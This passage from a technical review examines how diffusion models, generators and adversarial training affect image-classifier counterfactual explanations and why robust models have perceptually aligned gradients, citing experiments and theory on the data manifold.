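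Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that the classifier under study doesn't assign to the target. This would have removed every image from the untrained network. It wouldn't help with ConvNeXt, which assigns 95% of its images to the target whether their visible content comes from ConvNeXt or from the robust model.

### Diffusion without a robust model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoided the second classifier by making the diffusion model a filter. The filter F adds a little noise to an image and then removes it. The attack looks for an image x′ that minimizes

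L(F(x′), y) + λ · d(x′, x)

where y is the target class and d measures the distance from the original photograph x. The gradient passes back through every denoising step, so the filtered image moves by JJᵀg, with J now the Jacobian of the filter. Fine patterns that the filter would erase gain the attacker almost nothing. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), which concerns networks that output a quantity instead of a class, describes the filter as keeping the search on the data manifold, the small part of all possible pixel arrays near which natural images lie.

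A second stage reverses changes to the photograph that were unnecessary for the attack. For instance, the denoising may alter someone's hair when the attack concerns only the smile. Jeanneret and colleagues mark the areas that changed most, regardless of how those changes affect the classifier. They keep the changes there and return everything else to the original.

The method changed how a standard DenseNet-121 classified smiles or age in photographs of faces at least 95% of the time. For smiles, the results were closer to real photographs than those of the best earlier method, and a face recognition network matched 99.9% of them to the original person. The method worked without a robust model, whereas Augustin and colleagues got almost invisible changes without one. The difference may come from the simpler task, with one kind of subject and a single attribute, or from passing the gradient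 through the whole chain of denoising steps, but the two papers don't establish which.

A generator also changes several attributes together. Edits that targeted the smile changed almost three facial attributes on average, as counted by a separate network. This may not be a fault, since a smile involves more than the mouth, but the image doesn't show which of the changes the classifier responded to.

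Farid and colleagues instead used the diffusion model to filter the classifier's gradient. A diffusion model that accepts a class label makes one prediction with the label and one without it, and the difference shows how the model would make the image more like that class. In each small square of the latent image, their method compares this difference with the classifier's gradient and sets the gradient there to zero if the angle between them is above a threshold.

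Using the diffusion model to filter the classifier's gradient removes noise, but it could also remove evidence of real classifier errors. If a classifier associates coloured circles with flies, its gradient adds coloured circles to the image. A diffusion model that represents flies accurately would not add them, so the explanation would not show the mistake. Farid and colleagues report using their method to study classifier errors, so the filter doesn't hide all of them, but it favours explanations that agree with the diffusion model.

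### Perceptual geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that restricting the search to realistic images is not enough, because a capable generator can also produce adversarial images. They attribute this partly to how earlier methods measured distance.

One such method, which Pegios and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects for the generator's tendency to amplify the changes it makes easily. If the method measures distance in pixels, its step moves the image along J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg, which is the part of the gradient that the generator can produce, with no reweighting. In the two-pixel example, the first three gradients all give (0.5, 0.5), so the correction changes the length of the step, but we still can't tell from the step which of the three gradients the classifier had.

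Zaher and colleagues instead measure a change by how much it alters the activations in several layers of a robust network. A faint pattern that barely affects a robust network then counts as a small change, but it also gains no ground toward the look of the target class. The method doesn't start from the original photograph alone. It looks for a geodesic, the shortest path under this measure, from the photograph to a real example of the target class. The path is a series of codes z₀ to z_T, and the search first minimizes

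E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) · ‖hₖ(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(G(zᵢ))‖²

where hₖ gives the activations in layer k of the robust network, wₖ adjusts for the size of the layer, and δt is the spacing between points on the path. After 200 steps, the end of the path becomes free to move. For another 300 steps, the search also requires the classifier to give the target answer at the end point, with increasing weight. Every 50 steps, it moves the end back to the point on the path that is closest to the original and still gets the target answer.

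The researchers compared the method with four others on photographs of animals, using StyleGAN2 as the generator and VGG-19 networks as classifiers. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones in the features of a network, here a robust one, so lower is better. The semantic margin is positive when an image lies closer to photographs of the target class than to those of other classes.

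| Method | Changes the answer | Robust FID | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-distance penalty (REVISE) | 98% | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| Plain gradient steps in the code (VSGD) | 92% | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| Correction with pixel distance (RSGD) | 96% | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Correction with the classifier's features (RSGD-C) | 94% | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| Perceptual geodesics (PCG) | 95% | 9.1 | 0.74 |

All five methods almost always changed the classifier's answer. The one that did so most often had the worst semantic margin, so the success rate provides almost no information about whether the image looks like the target. The geodesics have a large margin, but the measures are somewhat biased towards them. Zaher and colleagues computed the margin with a different robust network from the one used in the search, but any robust network is likely to give high scores to similar features.

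The method shows more about how to make a good picture than about what the classifier responds to. In the first stage, the target content comes from a real photograph, the generator and the robust network, and the classifier under study only has to label the photograph correctly. In the second stage, the classifier mainly determines how far the path can move back toward the original. The experimenters report that different target photographs led to end points close to the original, so the choice of photograph isn't decisive. Using an untrained classifier, like the one Väth and colleagues used, would test the classifier's influence more directly.

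### What a generator cannot draw

In the two-pixel example, the gradient (2.5, −2.5) produced no step. If a classifier depends heavily on a pattern that the generator can't draw, the search will either stop or find a weaker cue that the generator can draw. So an attacker who gets no result, or only a sensible one, can't conclude that the classifier has no other weakness.

Fine texture is the clearest loss. Jeanneret and colleagues designed their filter to remove high-frequency patterns because people can't interpret them, but it removes these patterns even when the classifier learned them from the data. Ilyas and colleagues raised the same objection to smoothness rules.

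Song and colleagues loosened the restriction to the generator's images by letting the search add a small amount of pixel noise. Against the attacked network, this raised the success rate on house numbers from 84.2% to 91.6% but lowered it on faces from 91.1% to 86.7%. The noise made more difference on other networks, where it exposed a weakness that several classifiers shared and that searching with the generator alone had missed. One digit classifier with a robustness guarantee labelled 84.3% of the images correctly without the noise and 63.0% with it, although the noise limit there was large, at 0.3 on the pixel scale.

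The generator can also miss larger features. If a classifier of X-rays relied on a hospital's stamp in the corner, and the generator had learned from images without stamps, no latent code would produce one. The search would instead return changes to bones and lungs, making the classifier's reasoning look medically sound. Casper and colleagues list the quality of the generator as the main limit on their attack. A better generator would reduce such gaps, but the argument of Zaher and colleagues implies that it could also produce more adversarial images.

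A generator can also add content that the classifier doesn't use. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if an image synthesized for a lawn mower neuron contains grass, the neuron has probably learned to respond to grass. This inference is sound when the search is over pixels, as in the example of the railway tracks and trains. It is weaker when the generator was trained on photographs of mowers on lawns, because the generator may draw grass whenever it draws a mower. The test with altered photographs covered layout, colour and sharpness, but not surroundings such as grass. Covering the grass in real photographs and measuring the neuron's response would show whether the neuron itself responds to grass.

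## What the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers show

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself, whereas smoothness penalties, random shifts and generators only restrict the search. After this training, a plain gradient search over pixels often produces shapes that people can name. Several of the generator methods already relied on a classifier trained this way, called a robust model. Augustin and colleagues, for example, got readable edits from a standard model only after they mixed in a robust model's gradient.

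### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss that remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. For a deep network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the trainer approximates it with PGD, as Mądry and colleagues proposed. Training repeats four operations:

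1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each image against the current classifier, keeping the change within the budget ε.
3. Adjust the parameters θ to lower the loss on the attacked images, still using the correct labels.
4. Move on to the next batch, where the attack starts afresh against the updated classifier.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used seven attack steps, so each training update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. The L2 budget was 3 for ImageNet photographs and 0.5 for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Spread evenly across an image, either budget changes each pixel value by about two brightness levels, so a person can still recognize what the label describes.

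The budget is the main setting. With a budget of zero, the method is ordinary training. As the budget grows, the classifier can rely on fewer of the patterns that an attacker could reverse.

### What the budget removes

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise with a toy problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many features that are only weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.04 in the label's direction with a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.9% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on it.

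An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.08 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.04 to −0.04, which makes the ordinary classifier wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarially training a linear classifier makes it use only the strong feature.

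A linear classifier's input gradient is its list of weights, so adversarial training here replaces a gradient of 10,000 small, equal entries with one that has a single large entry. It also lowers accuracy by almost five percentage points, and no other method could avoid a loss of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues show that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered examples of this problem gets at most 19% right under attack.

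A similar trade-off appeared on real images. Adversarial training improved accuracy with few training examples, particularly for handwritten digits, but with the full datasets accuracy fell as the allowed perturbations grew. In linear classifiers of digits, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on just the strongly related pixels also produced a robust classifier, which suggests that the choice of features matters more than the attacks.

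However, the toy problem does not guarantee that people would recognize the strong feature. Training only requires the feature to remain predictive under perturbations within the budget, so experiments are needed to determine whether people can interpret a robust model's gradients.

### Reading a network's internal description of an image

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the input gradients of standard and robust models as pictures. The robust models' gradients matched features people see in the photograph, such as edges, much more closely. The researchers also searched for adversarial perturbations far larger than those used in training. As the search raised the robust model's loss, the image took on visible characteristics of another class.

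Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked one layer further in. A network's representation R(x) is the list of activations just before the class scores. In ResNet-50, the network they used, it contains 2,048 numbers. They took a source photograph x₁ and a target photograph x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimizes

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

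With a standard model, the search quickly found an image that still looked like the source but had nearly the same representation as the target. With a robust model, the image came to look like the target, and its representation stayed far from the target's until the search was allowed to change the image by much more than the training budget. So adversarial training affects the model well beyond the small neighbourhood that the training attacks covered.

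The search also worked when it started from random noise, so the source photograph can't account for these pictures. It even worked for photographs of objects outside the training classes. No generator filled in plausible details, so the 2,048 numbers must have retained enough information to recover the main content. As with VITAL, though, this shows what the network retains about an image but not which part of it determines the answer.

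In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues chose one number in the representation and searched for an image that made it as large as possible, without a smoothness penalty or any other aid. In standard models, this usually gave meaningless patterns or something close to the starting image. In robust models, maximizing the same number produced the same recognizable concept from different starting images, including noise. The photographs that gave that number its highest values also contained the concept. This agreement between the generated images and the photographs is better evidence than the clarity of the generated images, because Olah and colleagues had caught their mistake about the dog's head with the same kind of comparison.

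Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior on the features a network learns. They recommend training the network to ignore changes that people also ignore, so that it shares more of its blind spots with human vision. A plain search through a robust model involves fewer human preferences in the search itself but more in the training, because a person chose which changes the classifier must ignore. Those preferences affect what the classifier uses as well as what the picture shows.

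### Generating images with one classifier

Santurkar and colleagues took this further and used a single robust ResNet-50 in place of an image generator. To make an image of class y, they drew a starting image x₀ and looked for

x = argmin L(θ, x′, y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40

This is an ordinary targeted attack with a large budget, run for only 60 steps without a smoothness rule or discriminator. The same model could also fill in missing parts of photographs, sharpen small images and turn sketches into realistic animals.

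They compared the results with two GANs. The Inception Score is high when another classifier, Inception, labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. A lower FID is better.

| Source of the images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
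| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had a better Inception Score than BigGAN's but a much worse FID. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to their images being adversarial examples, which often transfer to other classifiers. The high Inception Score could therefore come partly from patterns that raise the score without making the images look more realistic to people. FID is the safer guide to realism. Still, the classifier had never been trained to generate images, and it labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

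### Where the starting images came from

The starting images already contained information about the target class. Santurkar and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the photographs of each class and drew the starting image from the target's distribution. Each draw is the class's average photograph plus a random blend of the ways its photographs differ from that average. If a class usually appears on grass, the starting image tends to be green where the grass usually is, before the search uses the classifier. For ImageNet, the researchers shrank the photographs by a factor of four before fitting the distribution, so the starting images were also coarse.

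This prior is more specific than the average spectrum in MACO, which is the same for every class. The search also stayed fairly close to its starting image, since it could move at most 40 in L2 distance, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Much of the colour and layout in the finished images must therefore have come from the starting image. A blend of hundreds of photographs has few sharp details, though, so the eyes, feathers and outlines probably came from the classifier.

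Other experiments in the same paper help separate the two. When the search started from photographs of one animal and aimed at another, the results still resembled the target, even though the starting images contained no statistics of the target class. But this search had much more freedom, because it ran for 500 steps with a distance limit of 300. The sketches are a similar case. A recognizable result therefore doesn't require a start drawn from the target class, though such a start probably helped with realism and variety, and all the scores in the table depend on it.

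They trained a model with an L-infinity budget to tell horses from zebras, then tried to turn zebras into horses. The edits were implausible, but they suggested that the model associated "horse" with blue sky. A generator trained to draw good horses might have hidden this shortcut. Others could test for it by replacing the sky in photographs of zebras and measuring the "horse" score.

### Three effects with one name

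Researchers call gradients like these perceptually aligned, but they don't all mean the same thing. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish three effects:

- The gradient at a photograph highlights the parts that matter for the class and ignores distractors such as the background.
- Following the gradient for many steps produces an image of the class.
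- Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph gives a visibly sharper map than a single gradient does. The technique is called SmoothGrad.

Evidence that a gradient's magnitude highlights an object is not automatically evidence that following the gradient would draw recognizable features, or vice versa. Suppose a gradient is large on every pixel of a bird and near zero elsewhere, but its signs alternate irregularly from pixel to pixel. A map of its magnitude would show a clean silhouette of the bird, but a search that followed the gradient would only add static to it. Following a different gradient might draw a convincing second bird in an empty patch of sky, but that gradient would score poorly as a map of the bird already there.

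Unlike the other two, SmoothGrad needs no change to the classifier. Averaging its gradients over noisy inputs in effect gives the gradient of a smoothed, more robust version of the network. Srinivas and colleagues attribute all three effects to robustness against changes that move inputs off the data manifold.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse link by training classifiers to have aligned gradients. The classifiers became significantly more robust on several datasets and architectures, and those with better-aligned gradients were more robust. This makes it less likely that readable gradients are an accidental by-product of training on attacked images.

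### Robustness from random noise

If readable gradients depend on robustness and not on the attacks used to achieve it, other robust classifiers should have them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which uses the noise-smoothed classifier itself to label images. Its answer comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class has an average score of p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, no change with an L2 size below

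(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the guaranteed distance is about 0.53.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, with no adversarial training. They ran targeted searches of 300 steps with an L2 budget of 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The images took on coherent features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. On a standard model, a search with the same budget only made the photograph look grainy.

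With more noise (σ = 1), the search tended to produce one whole instance of the target, while with less (σ = 0.25) it scattered parts of the target over the picture. To generate new images, the researchers used starting images fitted to the target class, as Santurkar and colleagues had. The results often lacked overall coherence, and one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

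Even in a plain search, maximizing the target class's raw score, before the softmax, gave images that looked more like the target than minimizing the usual loss did. The raw score depends only on evidence for the target, but the usual loss also falls when evidence for other classes weakens.

The network had trained on noisy images and the search also averaged gradients over noisy copies, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Using a single noisy copy per step made the images only slightly less developed, but this does not show that training mattered more, because the search drew new noise at each of its 300 steps and so still averaged over noise. Kaur and colleagues did not report applying the averaged gradient to a network trained on clean photographs, which would have separated the two contributions. They found that adding adversarial training to the smoothed classifier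 made little visible difference.

### Perturbations that change what people report

The evidence so far comes mostly from researchers judging their own images, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured what other people saw. They computed perturbations with a standard ResNet-50 and three robust versions trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The researchers also mixed in images of plain shapes to estimate and correct for careless answers.

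They focused on perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30, because random noise of that size doesn't change what people report. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of size 30 changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels. That is ten times the largest perturbation used to train the best model, and it is often plainly visible, but it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs.

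In the untargeted condition, the perturbations only had to make the model misclassify the image. With perturbations of size 30 from the model trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original animal. Perturbations of the same size from the standard model had almost no effect. People were still less sensitive than the networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust model, which was trained in the same way from a different random start.

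The targeted condition is a stronger test of readability because, as in the experiment of Elsayed and colleagues, image damage alone can't explain the results. At size 30, perturbations from the robust model led people to choose the target 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations from the standard model again had no targeted effect. Another control blended in a real photograph of the target animal. Within the same limit, the blend could contain only about 23% of that photograph, and people chose the target no more often than without it. The robust model's perturbations were therefore far more effective than a faint photograph of the target at the same size.

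The starting image mattered less than one might expect. People chose the target 51% of the time when the search started from photographs of the same nine categories from another source, 55% when it started from arbitrary internet pictures, and 70% when it started from uniform noise. The noise result is relevant to the findings of Santurkar and colleagues because uniform noise contains no class statistics. However, it needs careful interpretation, because noise contains no competing animal and people had to choose one of the nine categories. Gaziv and colleagues also note that for some targets the search from noise often failed to produce a convincing image.

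Changing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the very brief glimpses that Elsayed and colleagues used.

The training budget had an optimum. Gaziv and colleagues estimated how large a perturbation had to be before people chose the target more than 10% of the time:

| Source of the perturbation | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Robust model, budget 3 | 9 |
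| Robust model, budget 10 | 11 |
| Blending in a target photograph | 47 |
| Robust model, budget 1 | 196 |
| Standard model | not reached |

A model trained with a budget of 1 is robust in the ordinary sense, but its perturbations influenced people less efficiently than a blended photograph, so a small degree of robustness is not enough for this effect. A training budget of 10 worked slightly worse than a budget of 3. Models trained with an L-infinity budget had a much weaker targeted effect than those trained with an L2 budget.

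The experiment establishes that people and robust models respond to many of the same changes, but not that they do so for the same reasons. A perturbation might add both a beak and a faint texture, with people responding only to the beak and the model to both. The participants also chose from a list, which is easier than naming an object unprompted. Every network in the main comparison was a ResNet-50, as in the experiments of Engstrom, Santurkar and Kaur, so this line of evidence relies heavily on one architecture.

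### Guiding image generators

Researchers have since used robust gradients to steer generators that already produce good images. In classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient pushes each step of a diffusion model toward the requested class. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, argued that ordinary training is a poor way to get such gradients, because a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training constrains the gradients more, because it computes the loss on attacks built from them.

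Kawar and colleagues trained a new robust classifier on ImageNet photographs with every level of noise, because it has to judge noisy images. During training, they attacked each noisy image with an L2 budget of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, because a full attack on a very noisy image could have been too strong for the classifier early in training. They then generated 50,000 images with each form of guidance. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

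| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Standard classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

The robust classifier made the images more realistic but less varied. Most of the improvement in FID came from using any guidance at all, and switching from a standard to a robust classifier added little. In a survey of 200 pairs of images, though, 40.4% of the answers favoured the robust version, 32.4% favoured the standard one, and the rest indicated no difference.

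The small gap may understate the advantage of robust gradients. The standard classifier had also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients more readable, as Kaur and colleagues found. The diffusion model also received the class label directly, so it could draw the right object without help from either classifier. The comparison is therefore good evidence that robust gradients are useful, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the picture they supply.

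Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, used a robust classifier to correct the errors of a flow model, a generator that moves noise toward an image along a learned path and makes small errors on the way. Running the model backward from real photographs yields intermediate images that would lead to perfect results. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish these from the intermediate images of normal generation, then used its gradient to nudge each new image toward the better path. The gradient therefore points toward images that lead to a real photograph, rather than toward a class such as "dog".

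On CIFAR-10, a single correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable and further corrections helped only inconsistently. The researchers also had to train the gradient directly to point from a slightly noisy image back to the clean one, because otherwise the gradients were too small to be useful. A second network, trained only to output that direction and without a classifier, did slightly better, with an FID of 3.45 after one correction and 3.37 after eleven. Bojan and colleagues therefore used that network instead of the robust classifier for their larger experiment on ImageNet.

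## Why robust training makes gradients readable

After adversarial training, a model's gradients show recognizable features such as beaks and fur instead of noise, even though the training objective has no term for making gradients recognizable and treats all directions of change in the input alike.

Srinivas and colleagues explain this using the data manifold. A photograph can change in only a few directions and still look like a photograph, for example if the animal turns its head or the light fades. Changes in the vast majority of directions only add static. Training photographs never differ in those directions, so sensitivity to them doesn't improve a classifier's accuracy on those photographs. Robust training can therefore remove that sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas removing sensitivity to natural changes makes the classifier less accurate.

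### Changes on and off the manifold

At a photograph x, the natural directions of change form the tangent space, a flat approximation to the manifold near x. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a change lying in this space. Random noise u then splits into an on-manifold part, Pu, and an off-manifold part, u_off = u − Pu. Srinivas and colleagues define two quantities for a classifier output f. The first measures relative off-manifold robustness:

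ρ₁ = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

This is the share of the output's response to noise that comes from the off-manifold part. The second measures how far the input gradient is from lying in the tangent space:

ρ₂ = ‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Their first theorem states that the two are equal when the noise is very small. The proof takes three steps:

1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the dot product of ∇f(x) and u.
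2. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average square of that dot product is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². For the off-manifold noise, the same calculation gives σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part.
3. Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and leaves ρ₂.

A classifier thus ignores small off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies on the manifold. This equivalence doesn't imply that any trained classifier has a low ratio.

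### A linear example

Suppose every data point has the form (t, 0) and its label is t, so the data manifold is the horizontal axis. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its input gradient is (w₁, w₂).

| | Weights (1, 5) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at (t, 0) | t | t |
| Prediction at (t, 0.2) | t + 1 | t |
| Squared size of the weights | 26 | 1 |
| Share of the squared gradient off the axis | 96% | 0% |

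Both models fit the data perfectly. Ordinary training doesn't favor either one, because the second input is always zero in the data, so the loss doesn't depend on w₂. If w₂ starts at 5, gradient descent leaves it there. A perturbation can exploit that weight only by making the second input nonzero.

Adding a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the squared error shrinks w₂ to zero, because the error doesn't depend on w₂. The penalty also shrinks w₁, but not to zero, because the error grows as w₁ falls below 1. If t² averages 1, the best w₁ is 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 0.09 for λ = 10. At 0.09, the model barely responds to its input.

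Adversarial training has a similar effect here without a separate penalty. An L2 perturbation of size ε can shift a linear prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector, which is 5.1ε for (1, 5) and ε for (1, 0). To reduce this shift, the model must shorten its weight vector, and it can shrink w₂ without fitting the data any worse.

The result holds for linear models in general. With a penalty on weight size, the best weights are always a weighted sum of the training examples, so they have no component perpendicular to all of the examples. For deep networks, whose gradient differs at every image, Srinivas and colleagues give an argument but not a proof. If training penalizes the squared size of the gradient, that penalty splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to tell the classes apart, while reducing the off-manifold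 part doesn't, so training should reduce the off-manifold part first.

### The best possible classifier

A gradient that highlighted the grass behind a dog would lie on the manifold, but it wouldn't be quite readable in the way people expect. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels whose content is independent of the label. Their second theorem states that the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes its probabilities from the exact likelihood of each image under every class, is zero on the distractor.

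For equally common classes, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

The first term shows how to make the image more typical of class i. The sum is the average of the same quantity over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities, and it is subtracted from the first term. Take a photograph that the classifier considers 70% likely to be a cat and 30% a dog, and let class i be cat. If brightening a background pixel by one unit raises the log-density by 2 under either class, the entry for that pixel is 2 − (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2) = 0. The background cancels because the change affects both classes equally. A pixel on the ear keeps a nonzero entry if brightening it raises the log-density by 3 for cats and lowers it by 1 for dogs: 3 − (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1) = 1.2.

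Both theorems are proved, but applying them to real networks depends on two hypotheses. The first is that people find gradients readable if and only if the gradients lie on the signal. The second is that robust training makes real networks ignore changes off the signal. Srinivas and colleagues support both with experiments but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for the second.

The first hypothesis is also open to doubt as it stands, because the signal includes everything that predicts the label, whether or not people notice it. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the 10,000 weak features are all signal, and the most accurate classifier relies on them. A faint texture that separates cats from dogs in real photographs would be signal too, so a gradient could lie entirely on the signal and still look like static. The background can also be signal, even when it isn't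 part of the object. If cows usually stand on grass, the optimal classifier's gradient will highlight the grass. Srinivas and colleagues note that with many varied classes there may be no distractor at all.

### Tests on trained networks

To test the account, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using four methods at varying strengths: a penalty on gradient size, a penalty on how much noise changes the output, noisy training images, and L2 adversarial training. They estimated the tangent space at each image using an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers, then compared the network's response to random on-manifold and off-manifold changes of equal size.

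With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to the off-manifold changes than to the on-manifold ones. As robust training got stronger, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. Beyond some strength, the on-manifold response and accuracy fell too. The linear example follows the same order: w₂ disappears first without reducing accuracy, and a heavy penalty then shrinks w₁.

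A network can become more robust off the manifold than on it while most of its gradient still points off it, because off-manifold directions are far more numerous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with 128 on-manifold directions there are 2,944 off-manifold ones. If a network responds equally to both kinds of change, only 128/3,072 of its squared gradient, about 4%, lies on the manifold. Even if off-manifold changes move the output only a third as much as on-manifold ones, the on-manifold share is 28%.

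Srinivas and colleagues also needed a measure of readability. They compared each network's gradient with the score from a diffusion model, which is the direction that makes a noisy image more probable. For the comparison they used LPIPS, a measure based on the activations of the network AlexNet that tends to agree with people's judgements of similarity. On CIFAR-10 and on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then declined. They distinguish three regimes:

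- Weakly robust networks are accurate, but their gradients look like noise.
- In the middle regime, which they call Bayes-aligned, networks are still accurate and their gradients are readable.
- Excessively robust networks are inaccurate, and their gradients are less readable again.

The peak fits Gaziv and colleagues' human data, in which a training budget of 3 worked better than 1 or 10. But the linear example doesn't predict the decline after the peak, because its gradient stays on the axis however large the penalty gets.

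The score is an imperfect standard here because it shows how to make the whole image more probable, including the background, whereas the second theorem concerns only the signal. A separate experiment tested the signal directly. Each image contained a handwritten digit with a letter "A" placed at random above or below it, so the letter carried no information about the digit. A standard network was already more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much more so.

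Adding a third input to the linear example explains why the standard network was already partway to ignoring the letter. If this input varies at random and is unrelated to the label, any weight on it adds error to the predictions, so ordinary training removes that weight. Ordinary training fails to do this only for inputs that never vary in the data. The letter's position varied, so training pushed even the standard network somewhat towards ignoring the letter.

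### Distance from the image manifold

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by a different measurement in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They trained an image generator with an encoder for each of three datasets. They passed adversarial examples through the encoder and then the generator, and used the distance between each example and its reconstruction as the example's distance from the manifold. Adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

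They conjecture that a standard network's decision boundary is tilted. If two clouds of points lie side by side and both are nearly flat in the vertical direction, a vertical boundary separates them, but so does one that leans far to the side. The shortest path across the leaning boundary is mostly vertical, which leads away from the data. Adversarial training would make the boundary upright again, so that the shortest path across leads toward the other cloud. They found this in networks trained on two-dimensional data. The weights (1, 5) also give a leaning boundary, because the data don't force it to be upright.

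Kim and colleagues warn that a sharp picture may not describe what a network has learned, and they tested this separately. They replaced the pixels that the gradient marked as most important with a constant value, retrained a network on the damaged images and measured the loss of accuracy. In a second test, they replaced the least important pixels instead. Stronger adversarial training mostly produced gradients that did better on these tests, although the plain loss gradients of L2-trained networks were an exception in the second. Because a new network learns from the damaged images, the tests show which pixels carry information about the class, and these may differ from the pixels the original network relied on.

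It is less clear how the off-manifold part gets into a standard network's gradient. In the linear example, it is left over from the start of training. But *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that in deep networks, gradients align with the manifold in the first steps of training, and the alignment then deteriorates as the network fits the labels more closely. L2 adversarial training avoids this deterioration. So ordinary training seems to add off-manifold sensitivity as well as fail to remove it. One possible reason is that the network fits individual training images using whatever small differences distinguish them.

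### Classifiers as models of what images look like

The energy-based account starts from the classifier's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i for image x, one can also treat exp(fᵢ(x)), up to a constant, as the density of images of that class. The classifier then contains an implicit model of each class, and the gradient of a logit is the direction that makes the image more typical of the class under that model. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proposed that gradients are readable to the extent that this implicit model matches the real distribution of images.

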